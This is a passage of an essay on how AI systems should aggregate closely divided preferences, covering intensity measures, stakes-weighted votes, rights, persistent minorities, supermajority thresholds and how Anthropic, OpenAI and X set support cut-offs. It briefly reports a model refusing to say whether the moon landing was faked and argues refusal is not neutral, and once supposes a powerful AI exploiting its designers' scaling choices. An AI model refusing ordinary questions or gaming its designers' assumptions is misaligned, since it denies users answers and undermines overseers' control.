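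People can game the square rule by splitting their credits across accounts. Nine credits buy three votes from one account, but nine accounts with one credit each buy nine votes. A developer therefore needs to know that each annotator is one real person, which is already in doubt for paid online surveys. A group of real people can get the same advantage if each member spends a few credits on the questions the others care about. Whoever writes the list of questions can also influence the result, because adding a question that B's supporters care about deeply will draw their credits away from the original one.

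### Objections to counting intensity

Economists have long objected that nobody can compare one person's intensity with another's. If all of someone's utilities doubled, they would still rank every option in the same order, so nobody can tell from rankings alone whether that person cares twice as much as a neighbour. Echenique and colleagues present response times as a way to avoid the conclusion of Arrow's theorem, which proves that no procedure for combining rankings of three or more options meets a short list of reasonable conditions. The theorem depends on utilities not being comparable between people, and response times make them comparable only if everyone shares a decision threshold.

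Each of the other methods also relies on an assumption to put people on a common scale. Ge and colleagues give every person's weights the same overall size, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues fix the total spread of utilities, and quadratic voting gives everyone equal credits. A designer should treat these assumptions as decisions about fairness and record them that way. A powerful AI might also exploit whichever scale its designers chose.

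A system that declines to compare intensities still has to choose a response. If it picks A because 520 people prefer A and 480 prefer B, it acts as if everyone cared equally. As a claim about welfare, that needs as much evidence as any other comparison. Rough evidence can be enough when the difference in intensity is large. If B's supporters appear to care three times as much, B is the better choice unless that estimate is too high by a factor of almost 2.8. If they appear to care only 10% more, no existing method is accurate enough to justify overriding the count.

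This reply doesn't answer people who defend majority rule on grounds of equality, because they make no claim about welfare. In their view, equal citizens deserve equal votes however strongly they feel. Strong feeling is not a sign of good judgement, and a system that rewards it gives more power to fanatics than to people who have considered both sides. Vote budgets answer part of this objection, since everyone has the same budget and those who lose on one question have more left for the rest. But they work only when there are several questions to spread the budget across. If the only question is whether to cool the planet, a designer may have to choose between equal votes and greater welfare. The objection is weaker when a developer uses annotators' clicks only as evidence of what people like, because nobody has been promised an equal vote.

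A practical objection to measuring intensity is that people may exaggerate how strongly they feel. No single method prevents this, but a developer can check one measure against another. Someone who marks a preference as strong and picks the other response a week later probably did not feel strongly. If a group marks everything as strong, its ratings don't show which questions matter most to it, and the developer can rescale them so that each member's ratings have the same average size. Rescaling again assumes that everyone cares equally overall, but it preserves the differences between questions.

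People who care equally can also show it differently. Someone reading in a second language will answer slowly, which a designer who measures response time could mistake for indifference. Some people avoid the ends of any rating scale. If credits cost real money, the rich will seem to care more about everything. A designer can correct for some of this by comparing each person's answer with their own usual speed or ratings. This doesn't help people who have learned to expect little and honestly report a mild preference about something that matters a great deal to their lives. For them, the designer has to look at what they stand to lose.

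## Weighing what the minority stands to lose

How strongly people feel about a decision can be a poor guide to how much it affects them. Suppose a developer is deciding whether a chatbot should warn about dangerous combinations of medicines. A user on blood thinners who doesn't know that some common painkillers raise the risk of bleeding may barely mind losing the warnings, although the loss could put them in hospital. Another user may be furious that the chatbot ends its answers with a smiley face. A system that weighted preferences by intensity would give the second user more influence than the first, even if it measured intensity perfectly.

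In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that cases where people have learned to expect little are particularly difficult. Their example is women who support decisions that keep them in a subordinate position.

### Votes in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that everyone's power over a decision be proportional to their stakes in it. Feeling strongly about the decision would not by itself give anyone more power. Equal votes are then a special case, suited to decisions where stakes are roughly equal, which they think is a reasonable assumption for a general election.

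People who favor weighing what the minority stands to lose base their main moral argument on equal respect, which is also the usual argument for equal votes. If 520 people with little to lose outvote 480 with a great deal to lose, counting votes equally does not give the 480 people's interests equal consideration.

In a weighted vote on A and B, each person's weight is the difference between how well off they would be under A and under B. If everyone votes for their own interests, A wins when its supporters' gains add up to more than its opponents' losses. The weighted majority therefore always picks the option with the greater total benefit. It cannot produce a cycle, because the options can be ranked by total benefit. But each pair of options needs its own weights, since someone may have a lot at stake between A and B and nothing between B and C.

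Suppose 520 of 1,000 users want short answers about medicines (A) and 480 want the warnings (B). Three people estimate the stakes.

| Who estimates | Stake of each A supporter | Stake of each B supporter | Weighted votes, A to B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A product manager who thinks few people will come to harm | 1 | 1.05 | 520 to 504 | A |
| A pharmacist who has seen bad reactions | 1 | 4 | 520 to 1,920 | B |
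| A doctor who thinks warnings scare A's supporters off medicines they need | 3 | 2 | 1,560 to 960 | A |

The votes are the same in every row, so the estimator decides the result.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that people still need to vote when the stakes are already known, because stakes show how much a decision matters to someone, not which option is better for them. The pharmacist may know that people who take several medicines have more at stake without knowing whether they would find the warnings useful or frightening. And once the weights are fixed, nobody gains by voting insincerely.

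Estimators who agree on every fact can still disagree about the weights for moral reasons, and this can reverse the result when the majority is narrow. Brighouse and Fleurbaey allow extra priority for people who are worse off. They apply a function f to each person's situation before taking the difference, and f rises more slowly as people become better off. Suppose A would raise each of its 520 supporters from 81 to 100 on some scale of well-being, and B would raise each of its 480 supporters from 16 to 36. Without the function, A wins by 520 × 19 to 480 × 20, or 9,880 to 9,600. If f is the square root, each A supporter has a weight of 1 and each B supporter a weight of 2, so B wins by 960 to 520.

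Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that stakes depend on a theory of justice. People who want votes to reflect stakes also disagree about the formula. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, defend a different criterion and argue that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's faces serious objections. It is also unclear who counts as having a stake. da Silva (2024), in *A(nother) Democratic Case for Federalism*, uses the example of a fishing quota in Maine. If only direct effects on vital interests count, the decision may belong to Maine's fishers. If any non-trivial effect counts, people in California who eat the fish have a claim too.

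Voluntary voting can do some of this weighting without an estimator. Brighouse and Fleurbaey describe a 40% minority with high stakes that wins because enough of the less concerned majority stay at home. For that to happen, more than a third of the majority must stay at home. With a 520 to 480 split, only 41 of the 520 need to. Developers who pay annotators to answer every question remove this effect unless annotators can click a "both are fine" button.

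### Rights as limits on any majority

A right takes some decisions away from any majority, however large. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* distinguishes two kinds of limit on a majority's authority. An internal limit comes from whatever gives majorities their authority. If that is the equality of citizens, a majority has no authority to take away the minority's votes. An external limit comes from an independent value, such as bodily integrity, which may outweigh the majority's authority.

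Both kinds apply to AI systems. If 520 users voted that a chatbot should ignore feedback from the other 480, they would remove the means by which anyone could change the result. If five of nine friends voted to have a group assistant reveal why another member has stopped drinking, the objection would be that this violates the member's privacy. *Justice After Identity* (2026) gives the conflict between majority preference and individual liberty as one reason to treat alignment as a question of justified governance rather than preference matching.

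Brighouse and Fleurbaey also derive rights from proportionality, arguing that if only one person has a stake in a decision, that person should have all the power over it. Rights are easier to apply than weights here, because we don't need a precise estimate of the friend's stake to see that the other eight should not vote on the matter.

Protecting individual choices can mean rejecting an option that everyone prefers. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that no rule can meet two apparently modest requirements for every possible set of preferences: letting at least two people each decide one matter of their own, and ranking one option above another whenever everybody prefers it. His example, which the economics website Econlib retells, concerns a single copy of the novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover*.

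| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude gets to decide whether he reads the book and would rather not, so "nobody reads it" ranks above "Prude reads it". Lewd gets to decide whether he reads it and would like to, so "Lewd reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it". But both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", which completes a cycle.

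*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies the theorem to two annotators who rank three statements about whether a political party is fascist. The theorem fits this case poorly, because what a chatbot tells the public about a party is neither annotator's private business. It matters more for personal settings. A developer that lets users control their own settings cannot also promise to deliver whatever all of them would prefer, because some of those preferences will be about other people's settings. The simplest response is to ask people separately what they want for themselves and for others, and to ignore the second answer where a right applies. Another is to use everyone's preferences to choose the list of rights, but not to override a right already on it.

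### A fixed floor before preferences

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose a different way to limit majorities. They argue that developers should stop treating combined human preferences as the target of alignment and start from a minimum standard that no vote can lower. An AI system's objective would be competence, meaning results that hold up in the world, and accuracy, honesty and lawfulness would be constraints on it. The system could not break a constraint to get a better result, so it could not tell a patient a comforting lie even if the lie would improve the patient's health.

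Above the floor, they let language, formality and local conventions vary freely with people's preferences. Recommendations can vary freely too when no external standard shows one side to be correct, as with growth versus conservation or direct versus indirect communication. A 52 to 48 split over whether feedback should open with a draft's faults is one of these cases, so the floor doesn't settle it.

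They support the floor with examples of harmful views and practices that are common. UNICEF estimates that about 30% of adults worldwide think children need physical punishment, and in some countries a majority do. In surveys in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, about nine in ten people said that getting a job through personal connections was common. An AI system that adapted to local practice would help perpetuate this kind of hiring.

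Pluralists, who want AI to reflect the variety of human values, reply that the floor is the product of a particular culture and that calling it universal only hides this. They also question its legitimacy, since nobody voted for it. Kazeev and Phan concede that they write from within a tradition, but argue that each part of the floor can be checked against something other than opinion: accuracy against reality, competence against outcomes, honesty against what the model represents as true, and lawfulness against whether rules apply predictably to everyone. On legitimacy, they point out that aligning AI to aggregate preference in practice means aligning it to whichever people the annotation budget paid for. The two sides are closer than this suggests, because leading pluralist proposals already exclude hateful or unreasonable responses.

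The floor does not protect minorities where they most need it. Its requirements of accuracy and competence may rule out telling parents that hitting children works, but a law against same-sex relationships, which Kazeev and Phan report in 67 countries, could be perfectly predictable and evenly enforced. Kazeev and Phan treat unjust laws as a separate problem. To protect people from such laws, a designer has to add rights to the floor. Rights have no external benchmark of the kind that accuracy has, so the pluralists' objection again applies in full.

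### When the same people always lose

A single loss by 52 to 48 is easier to accept if the losers can expect to win next time. Suppose 1,000 people make 100 decisions, each by 520 votes to 480. If people split at random each time, nearly everyone wins between 42 and 62 of them. If the same 520 people vote together every time, they win all 100 and the other 480 people win none. The vote counts and the average share of people who get their way are the same in both cases, so an auditor can tell them apart only by linking each person's votes across decisions and counting how often each person wins.

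Political theorists call a group like the 480 a persistent minority. Arash Abizadeh, quoted by da Silva, defines such a group as one whose preferences are "negatively correlated with those of a persistent majority" across many issues over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this problem from the tyranny of the majority, because the majority may sincerely be trying to treat the minority well. A chatbot's spelling, jokes, holiday greetings and recipe suggestions each matter little, but a group that loses on all of them is left with a product made for other people.

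Weighting votes by stakes does not help the minority if the stakes are equal in every decision, because the 520 still always win. Giving priority to people who are worse off lets the minority win some decisions, provided the system keeps track of past results. Suppose everyone starts at 100 on the well-being scale, each win adds 1, and f is again the square root. The majority wins the first 18 decisions. By then its members are far enough ahead for the minority's weighted votes to win the nineteenth. Over 100 decisions, the majority wins about 62 and the minority about 38.

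In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021), Abizadeh argues that strict majority rule can violate political equality, the value people use to defend it. Members of a persistent majority, he says, have a "power of numbers", because whenever one of them wants something, most other voters tend to want it too. If French Canadians always lost national votes, they would not be the political equals of other Canadians. Federalism can restore equality by giving them some decisions of their own.

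Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, doubt that belonging to the majority makes a voter more powerful. In their example, 2,000,001 white voters always vote for white supremacy and 1,000,000 black voters always vote against it. A single voter of either race who switched sides would not change the result. They compare the majority voter to a man who prays for rain only when the forecast predicts it. It usually rains after he prays, but he has no power over the weather. They do not deny that the black voters have a complaint, which may be about their unmet preferences, the oppressive policy, or the power of the white voters as a group. The designer of an aggregation system need not settle which, because a record of who keeps losing, and what they lose, is relevant to all three.

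Some majoritarians think holding more votes would help minorities. Stojanović (2026), in *Direct democratic majority rule as a permanent solution*, argues that people belong to many groups at once, so frequent referendums will put everyone on the winning side some of the time. This is plausible where people who disagree on one question often agree on others, and a developer can check whether they do if each person's answers are linked across questions.

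### Averaging preferences instead of votes

Combining people's values once and applying the result to every case might seem to protect a minority better than a separate vote on each case. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) describes one such scheme, using data from the Moral Machine website, which asked visitors which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The paper used 18,254,285 of these choices, from 1,303,778 people. Its method gives each person a list of weights for features of the two outcomes, averages the lists, and has the car follow the average.

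Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, worked out how a minority fares under this method. They assume two groups whose members all think alike, and draw each group's list of weights as an arrow of length 1. If the angle between the arrows is φ, the groups disagree on φ/180° of cases. A minority with share α of the population pulls the average away from the majority's arrow by an angle δ, where

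tan δ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ)

and it gets its way in δ/φ of the disputed cases.

| Angle between the groups | Cases they dispute | Disputed cases a 30% minority wins | Disputed cases a 48% minority wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% | 48% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% | 47% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% | 44% |
| 170° | 94% | 4% | 36% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A 30% minority always wins less than 30% of the disputes, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more. A 48% minority wins a nearly proportional share until the groups disagree about almost everything, whereas a separate majority vote on each dispute would give it nothing.

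This result depends on honest answers. Feffer and colleagues prove that whatever the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate in the opposite direction until the average matches its own true preferences. In a stable outcome, where neither group would gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. Such an outcome exists only when φ is less than 180° − arcsin(α/(1 − α)). The limit is about 155° for a 30% minority and about 113° for a 48% minority. Above the limit, each side keeps having a reason to change its answers, and the car's behaviour depends on who adjusted last.

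Real annotators have less opportunity to do this, because they answer individual questions and seldom know how the other side will answer. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that the groups would not need to coordinate, but with a million voters each person has little reason to bother, though an organised campaign might. Taking the median of each weight removes an individual's incentive to misreport, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest.

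### The case for counting heads

Majoritarians have good reasons to distrust all this protection, since what a minority stands to lose may be a privilege. *When Should the Majority Rule?* (2025) distinguishes limits on majorities that protect individual rights from those that protect actors who are already powerful, such as armies and monarchies, and argues that some limits subvert democracy. Brighouse and Fleurbaey acknowledge that the old rule restricting the vote to property owners relied more or less on their own principle, since people believed that only taxpayers had a stake. If a chatbot stops giving one group's opinions the most prominence, that group does lose something, but a system that measures the loss against the group's current position will treat its existing advantage as an entitlement.

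People who stand to lose also have a strong incentive to exaggerate their losses. Fixing the weights in advance may remove the incentive to vote dishonestly, but people will then try to influence how the weights are set. Organised groups with lawyers and researchers will describe their losses more persuasively than people who do not know they are affected, even though weighting by stakes was meant to help the people who do not know.

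The strongest objection to having an AI system rank stakes is that the system would be making the political judgment itself. In a 52 to 48 vote, a 9% error in the estimated stakes can reverse the result. The closer the vote, the more the outcome depends on the system's estimates rather than the votes.

Counting votes equally also rests on a judgment that everyone's stakes are equal, but anyone can check the count, and it leaves no discretion to whoever would estimate the stakes. Wodak (2024), in *Which Majority Should Rule?*, defends rule by the popular majority but notes that his view is compatible with weighting votes by stakes.

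An AI system should follow the majority by default and override it only when the minority has much more to lose, based on evidence that the majority could examine. The pharmacist's estimate might meet that standard if hospital records supported it, but a language model's impression that one side has 10% more to lose would not. Human developers should write down which kinds of loss qualify before they see the votes.

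### Questions for sorting cases

Four questions help to separate the narrow votes that a designer can simply follow from those that need more care.

1. Who bears the loss? If B's supporters lose only a style they like, the count can stand. If the loss falls on people who never voted, such as patients whose carers use the chatbot, the count leaves out the stakes that matter most. If the matter concerns one person alone, there should be no vote.
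2. How severe is it? The designer should describe what happens to the worst-affected people, not only to the average B supporter. An average can hide 20 people in hospital among 460 who are mildly annoyed.
3. Can anyone undo it? A developer can restore a deleted warning next week, but not the health of someone who needed it this week. The test is whether the people affected can recover, not whether the software can.
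4. Do the same people keep losing? The designer should look up how often B's supporters have won before. If they have lost the last 30 decisions, a trivial thirty-first is a good one to let them win.

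## Setting how large a majority is needed before the system acts

Under simple majority rule, 520 votes out of 1,000 are enough for a system to choose response A. Many institutions require more than a simple majority before they act. The US Congress needs two-thirds of each house to override a president's veto, and an English jury needs at least ten of its twelve members to convict. A designer who wants a similar safeguard has to decide how large a majority to require and what the system should do when neither side reaches it.

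### The case for 50% plus one

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, simple majority rule is the only rule that meets a short list of conditions. Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, set out five:

1. Universal domain. The rule gives a result, which may be a tie, for every possible set of votes.
2. Anonymity. Only the number of votes on each side matters, not who cast them.
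3. Symmetry. If everyone switched sides, the result would switch too.
4. Monotonicity. Extra votes for A never turn the result against A.
5. Positive responsiveness. If the result is a tie and one person switches to A, A wins.

The proof eliminates every rule except simple majority. Under anonymity, the result can depend only on the absolute margin. Monotonicity means a bigger lead never hurts A, so A wins at or above one margin, B wins at or below a lower one, and any margin in between is a tie. By symmetry, the two thresholds are equally far from zero, so if A needs a lead of 100 votes, B does too. But then a lead of 50 would be a tie that one person switching sides would not break, which violates positive responsiveness, so only an equal vote can be a tie.

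In 1969, the political scientists Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor showed that if any two voters are as likely to disagree as to agree, simple majority rule gives each voter the best chance of being on the winning side. Suppose five friends each toss a coin to decide whether to vote for changing restaurants. If a change needs three votes, each friend gets their way 69% of the time. The figure falls to 62.5% if a change needs four votes, and to 53% if it needs all five. Majority rule does best because it always puts the larger group on the winning side. This advantage nearly disappears in large groups. With 1,000 such voters, simple majority rule gives each a 51.3% chance of getting their way, while a 60% rule, which would almost never allow a change, gives 50%.

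Turnout complicates the argument from equality. Novak (2014) points out in *Majority Rule* that if a vote is valid with 51 of 100 members present, 26 people can decide for all 100. In Novak's view, majority rule guarantees equal influence only if it requires more than half of everyone entitled to vote. By that standard, 260 votes for A out of 500 replies would not be enough if the developer had asked 1,000 people.

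The symmetry assumption is reasonable only if wrongly choosing A is about as bad as wrongly choosing B, and the anonymity assumption only if people have roughly equal amounts at stake. The Rae–Taylor result counts every win as equally valuable. It also assumes that there are no factions, so it does little to justify majority rule to 480 people who always vote together and always lose.

### A threshold for unequal stakes

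Suppose a share s of the population supports a change. Each supporter gains 1 unit of benefit from it, and each opponent loses k units. The change increases total welfare if s × 1 is greater than (1 − s) × k, which means

s > k/(1 + k)

If each opponent loses as much as each supporter gains (k = 1), the required support is 50%. It rises to 67% if each opponent loses twice as much (k = 2) and to 75% if each loses three times as much (k = 3).

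In the running example, each of A's 520 supporters has 1 unit at stake, and each of B's 480 supporters has 3. The required support depends on which response is already in use.

| Response in use | Proposed change | k | Required support | Actual support | Result by the formula | Result under a 60% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | 3 | 75% | 52% | B | B |
| A | B | 1/3 | 25% | 48% | B | A |

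The formula picks B either way because it protects the people with more to lose. A fixed 60% rule favors whoever likes the current response, since that response stays in place unless 60% vote to change it. If B's supporters suffer under the current response and win a future vote with 55%, the 60% rule would leave them worse off than simple majority rule would.

A modest argument for favouring the status quo is that change itself can be a nuisance. Suppose switching makes everyone worse off by c units because they have to get used to the new response. The required support is then (k + c)/(1 + k), which is 55% when k = 1 and c = 0.1. A designer can defend a threshold like that by measuring the nuisance, but a round number such as 60% needs some other defence.

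### A threshold for unequal errors

Sometimes the difficulty is that nobody knows whether acting is right. Let p be the probability that it is. Wrongly acting costs L and wrongly waiting costs G, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × L and the expected cost of waiting is p × G. Acting has the lower expected cost when

p > L/(L + G)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, anything above 50% is enough. Goodin and List put the standard for a criminal conviction at about 95%. By this formula, that standard implies that convicting an innocent person is 19 times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. The standard in a civil trial is just over 50%, which treats a mistake against either party as equally bad.

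The two formulas look alike, but k/(1 + k) is a share of people and L/(L + G) is a probability. More data can raise a designer's confidence from 75% to 95%, but support rises by that much only if people change their minds.

Suppose people vote on a question of fact and each has a 51% chance of being right. Goodin and List rearrange Condorcet's jury formula to calculate the lead required for a given level of confidence in the majority's answer. With even prior odds, 95% confidence requires a lead of 74 votes, regardless of how many people vote.

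| Voters | Votes needed for 95% confidence | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87 to 13 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 537 to 463 | 53.7% |
| 10,000 | 5,037 to 4,963 | 50.4% |

(These figures assume independent voters, and even slight correlations between their errors would raise them a lot.)

A safety team that needs 95% confidence would be wrong to require 95% of the votes, since 54% of 1,000 independent votes would be enough. When opinion is closely divided, the opposite mistake is more tempting, which is to treat high confidence that a majority exists as if it were a large majority. If a random sample of 1,000 people splits 520 to 480, we can be about 90% confident that most of the population prefers A. But if each of B's supporters would lose three times what each of A's would gain, A needs 75% support, and the best estimate of its support is still 52%.

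A designer may need both formulas when the true level of support is uncertain. Suppose k is 1.05, so A needs the support of 51.2% of the population. If A gets 520 votes in a sample of 1,000, there is about a 69% chance that it has that much support. If wrongly switching to A is three times as harmful as wrongly keeping B, the designer needs 75% confidence before switching and should collect more votes. When both formulas are used, L and G should cover only harms that k leaves out, such as the expense of switching back, so that the minority's losses aren't counted twice.

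### Actions that cannot be undone

The formula L/(L + G) treats waiting as a final decision, but people can often wait and decide later. Suppose 520 of 1,000 members of a club want its shared AI assistant to erase the club's old conversations, and 480 want to keep them. Wrongly erasing them would do 10 units of harm, and so would wrongly keeping them permanently. Under the formula, the club should erase them if it is more than 50% confident that erasing them is right.

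Now suppose that keeping the conversations for one more year causes a loss of only 1 unit if erasing them is right, and that the members will know by the end of the year which choice was better. The expected loss from waiting is then p × 1 instead of p × 10, so the club should erase the conversations now only if p exceeds 10/(10 + 1), or about 91%. Economists call the benefit of keeping both choices open an option value.

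Postponing a decision has option value only if the system collects new evidence in the meantime. At 80% confidence, erasing now has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10, or 2 units, and a year's delay has a loss of 0.8. If the club waits and learns nothing, it will erase the conversations anyway and incur both losses. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if there is more than a 40% chance that the year will settle the question.

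It is often better to look for a reversible version of the action. The club could lock the conversations away for a year instead of erasing them. If that turned out to be wrong, the harm would be perhaps 1 unit, and the required confidence would fall back to 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. A narrow majority could then get most of what it wants immediately.

Waiting can also do irreversible harm. If someone might steal the conversations during the year, the expected cost of delay could be 5 units rather than 1, and the required confidence would be 67%. A designer should therefore check both choices for permanent effects before calling either of them cautious. (The same reasoning supports conservative action by an AI powerful enough to change the whole planet, though the numbers would be much harder to estimate.)

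### What special majorities protect

Goodin and List distinguish two kinds of special majority. Under an asymmetrical rule, a change needs, say, 60% support, and otherwise the default option wins. Under a symmetrical rule, either option needs 60% to win, and if neither reaches it, the group has chosen neither.

No rule can give a minority a veto over both outcomes, treat the two options alike and avoid ties when one side has more votes. Suppose any 401 of 1,000 people can block either outcome. If the vote is 520 to 480, each side can block the other, so the result is a tie unless one side loses its veto. Simple majority rule gives up the vetoes, a rule that requires a supermajority for only one option gives up equal treatment, and a rule that requires a supermajority for both options allows ties.

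The main objection to a 60% rule is that it lets 41% of people keep the status quo against the wishes of the other 59%, even though the status quo could not have won 60% support either. Goodin and List accept this objection to asymmetrical rules unless there is an independent reason to favour the default, as there is for presuming a defendant innocent. They think those who want the bias should have to justify it.

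Their defence of symmetrical rules is stronger when a group has a sensible third option. In one of their examples, a drug might relieve a mild condition or might have mild side effects. The state approves the drug if it is 90% certain that the drug works, bans it if it is 90% certain that the drug does more harm than good, and otherwise lets shops sell it without official approval. A chatbot's equivalent of the unapproved drug might be a response that users can switch on but the developer does not recommend.

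Without such an option, a symmetrical rule can do as much damage as an asymmetrical one. In Ukraine's parliamentary elections of 1994, a candidate needed the support of more than half of all registered voters. Low turnout left many seats empty, and Goodin and List report that this in effect helped the Communist Party. They propose passing an undecided question to another body, much as a lower court's judgment stands when an appeal court divides equally. The question could go to the member states in a federal system, or to individual users in the case of a chatbot.

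Special majorities have another advantage for anyone who is writing a rulebook, because they can prevent contradictions between rules. Suppose participants vote on three statements about a chatbot, and a third of them hold each of these sets of views:

| | It should not give medical advice | A warning about combining medicines is medical advice | It should not give such warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
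| First third | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| Second third | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| Last third | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |

Two-thirds of participants agree with each of the first two statements, which together forbid the warnings, but two-thirds also want the warnings. A bar above two-thirds keeps the system from adopting contradictory rules like these. If more than two-thirds accept each of three rules, fewer than one-third reject each one. Together, those groups can't include everyone, so at least one person accepts all three rules. If that person's views are consistent, the three rules are too. For s linked statements, the bar has to be above (s − 1)/s to guarantee this, which is 75% for four statements and 87.5% for eight.

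### The status quo for a model that has to answer

When a legislature fails to pass a new law, the old one stays in force. If 52% of people want a chatbot to answer a question one way, 48% want another, and the rule requires 60%, the default is less obvious, but the chatbot still has to do something when a user asks. The developer could have it refuse to answer, do whatever it would have done without training on the disputed point, or keep the previous version's behaviour.

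Refusing to answer is often not neutral. Rae, whom Goodin and List quote, challenges anyone to postpone a decision on whether abortion is legal in a way they could explain to a pregnant woman. Likewise, refusing to tell a user whether two medicines are safe together is not a compromise. The Collective Constitutional AI experiment provides some evidence of this. Huang and colleagues compared a model trained on the public's principles with one trained on Anthropic's. The public's model matched the political opinions of every group, from very conservative to very liberal, 2 to 3 percentage points less well. They attribute this to its declining more often to give an opinion, which would mean that refusing moved it further from every group instead of midway between them. The model trained on Anthropic's principles also refused when it should have answered, and would not say whether the moon landing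 was faked.

Developers who leave a disputed principle out of a rulebook get the untrained model's habit by default, and that habit may depend on something as arbitrary as a response's length. They should at least sample the model's answers to find out what the habit is.

The previous version is the closest equivalent to an existing law. Users have adapted to it, and its faults are better known. But it may be an accident of history. Suppose two developers have identical users, who prefer response A to response B by 520 to 480. One developer launched with A and the other with B. If both then require a 60% majority for any change, each keeps the response it launched with, although only one has the majority's choice.

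For an easily reversible choice, such as the order of comments on a draft, a simple majority is usually the better rule, perhaps with a slightly higher threshold to account for the nuisance of switching. A developer with good reason to give the previous version extra protection can make that protection temporary. For example, a change might need 60% support in the first year after a release and a simple majority after that. This gives people time to discover problems with the change without letting 41% of users block it indefinitely.

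### Thresholds in three systems

Anthropic, OpenAI and the social network X have all run systems that decide which items have enough public support. When an item falls short, a default stays in place, but the threshold and the default differ greatly between systems.

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, set the most explicit bar in their Collective Constitutional AI experiment. They scored each public statement by multiplying two opinion groups' rates of agreement with it. Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95, which put the cut-off at 0.723. They chose this method to make the two documents comparable, and because they thought a similar length would make training more likely to work, rather than on the basis of a theory of fairness. The median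 statement scored 0.70, so more than half of the statements missed the cut, some narrowly.

The bar of 0.723 is higher than it looks, because each group needs about 85% agreement if both agree equally often. Because one group was nearly twice the size of the other, at least 82% of all participants had to agree, whichever group agreed more. With three groups instead of two, each would have needed about 90%, so the result depends partly on how many groups the analyst finds. "Pass" votes also count against a statement. If 80% of each group agreed and the other 20% passed, the score would be 0.64, and the statement would fail although nobody opposed it.

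Few statements divided people as evenly as 52 to 48. The median gap between agreement and disagreement was 75 percentage points. Two statements failed for lack of consensus between the groups. One was that the AI should put the common good before individual rights, and the other was that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. The final constitution includes both encouraging the common good and respecting human autonomy, but doesn't rank them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model. They also mention that, instead of using a cut-off, they could have kept every statement and used the higher-scoring ones more often in training. Narrowly supported statements would then have had a little influence instead of none.

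OpenAI published no numerical threshold for its 2025 study of public input on the Model Spec. Researchers or an AI model turned participants' rankings of responses into proposed rules. Participants never voted on the proposals, so nobody knows what share supported each one. In the automated version, a proposal did well if it brought the Model Spec's rankings closer to the participants'. That test alone would favour a narrow majority. If 520 people prefer A and 480 prefer B, changing a rule from favouring B to favouring A raises agreement from 48% to 52%. OpenAI partly avoided this by concentrating on shared preferences, which left the existing text as the default on divided questions.

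Broad support was not enough for adoption either. OpenAI's reviewers also considered safety policy, practical limits and risks not visible in the rankings, and were less likely to change rules that ranked higher in the Model Spec's order of authority. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the study, many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular people, and OpenAI declined because of the risk of large-scale manipulation. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI deferred until it had better safeguards. These decisions may well have been right, but an auditor cannot check them against a threshold the developer never stated. It would help to publish the level of support for each proposal beside the reason for rejecting it.

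Community Notes, on X, lets users attach explanatory notes to other people's posts and rate one another's notes. It is designed to show notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, describes the basic model, in which each rating is the sum of an overall average, the rater's general leniency, the note's own score, the political agreement between rater and note, and random error. X shows the note only if the note's own score reaches a cut-off.

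Suppose 600 raters belong to one political camp and 400 to the other, and the camps are equally far from the centre. Apart from the adjustments for leniency and the overall average, a note's own score is then the average of the two camps' approval rates.

| Note | Approval in the camp of 600 | Approval in the camp of 400 | Share of all raters | Average of the two camps | Product of the two rates |
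|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 10% | 52% | 45% | 0.08 |
| Y | 52% | 52% | 52% | 52% | 0.27 |
| Z | 94% | 10% | 60% | 52% | 0.09 |

A simple majority of raters approves of all three notes. The model ranks Y above X because X's majority comes from the larger camp. But it gives Y and Z the same score, even though nine in ten members of the smaller camp reject Z. Enthusiasm in one camp can make up for hostility in the other, so the basic equation does not guarantee approval from people who disagree politically, although Stanford describes the model as requiring it. Multiplying the rates, as Huang and colleagues did, penalises Z much more heavily. A designer who prefers the Community Notes model could get a similar effect by fitting it so that it attributes approval to political agreement wherever possible.

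A high cut-off will probably keep a narrowly supported note such as Y hidden. That is sensible when a misleading note would do more harm than a missing one. During a fast-moving rumour, such as one about contaminated water, the missing note may do more harm, and the same cut-off could be too high.

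## Sharing the outcome or finding a compromise

With any threshold, one side still gets what it wanted and the other gets nothing. But when 520 people want response A and 480 want response B, they may not all have to get the same result. A chatbot can start its feedback with the faults for one user and with the strengths for another. If asked whether abortion is wrong, it can present more than one position in the same answer. Other choices need a single result, since nine friends eating together need one restaurant and everyone shares the same climate. Some choices that seem indivisible can be shared over time. If the nine friends eat together every week, they can have ramen five weeks out of nine and tapas the other four.

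### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways for a language model to reflect disagreement instead of settling it.

| Form | What the model does | With a 52 to 48 split | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
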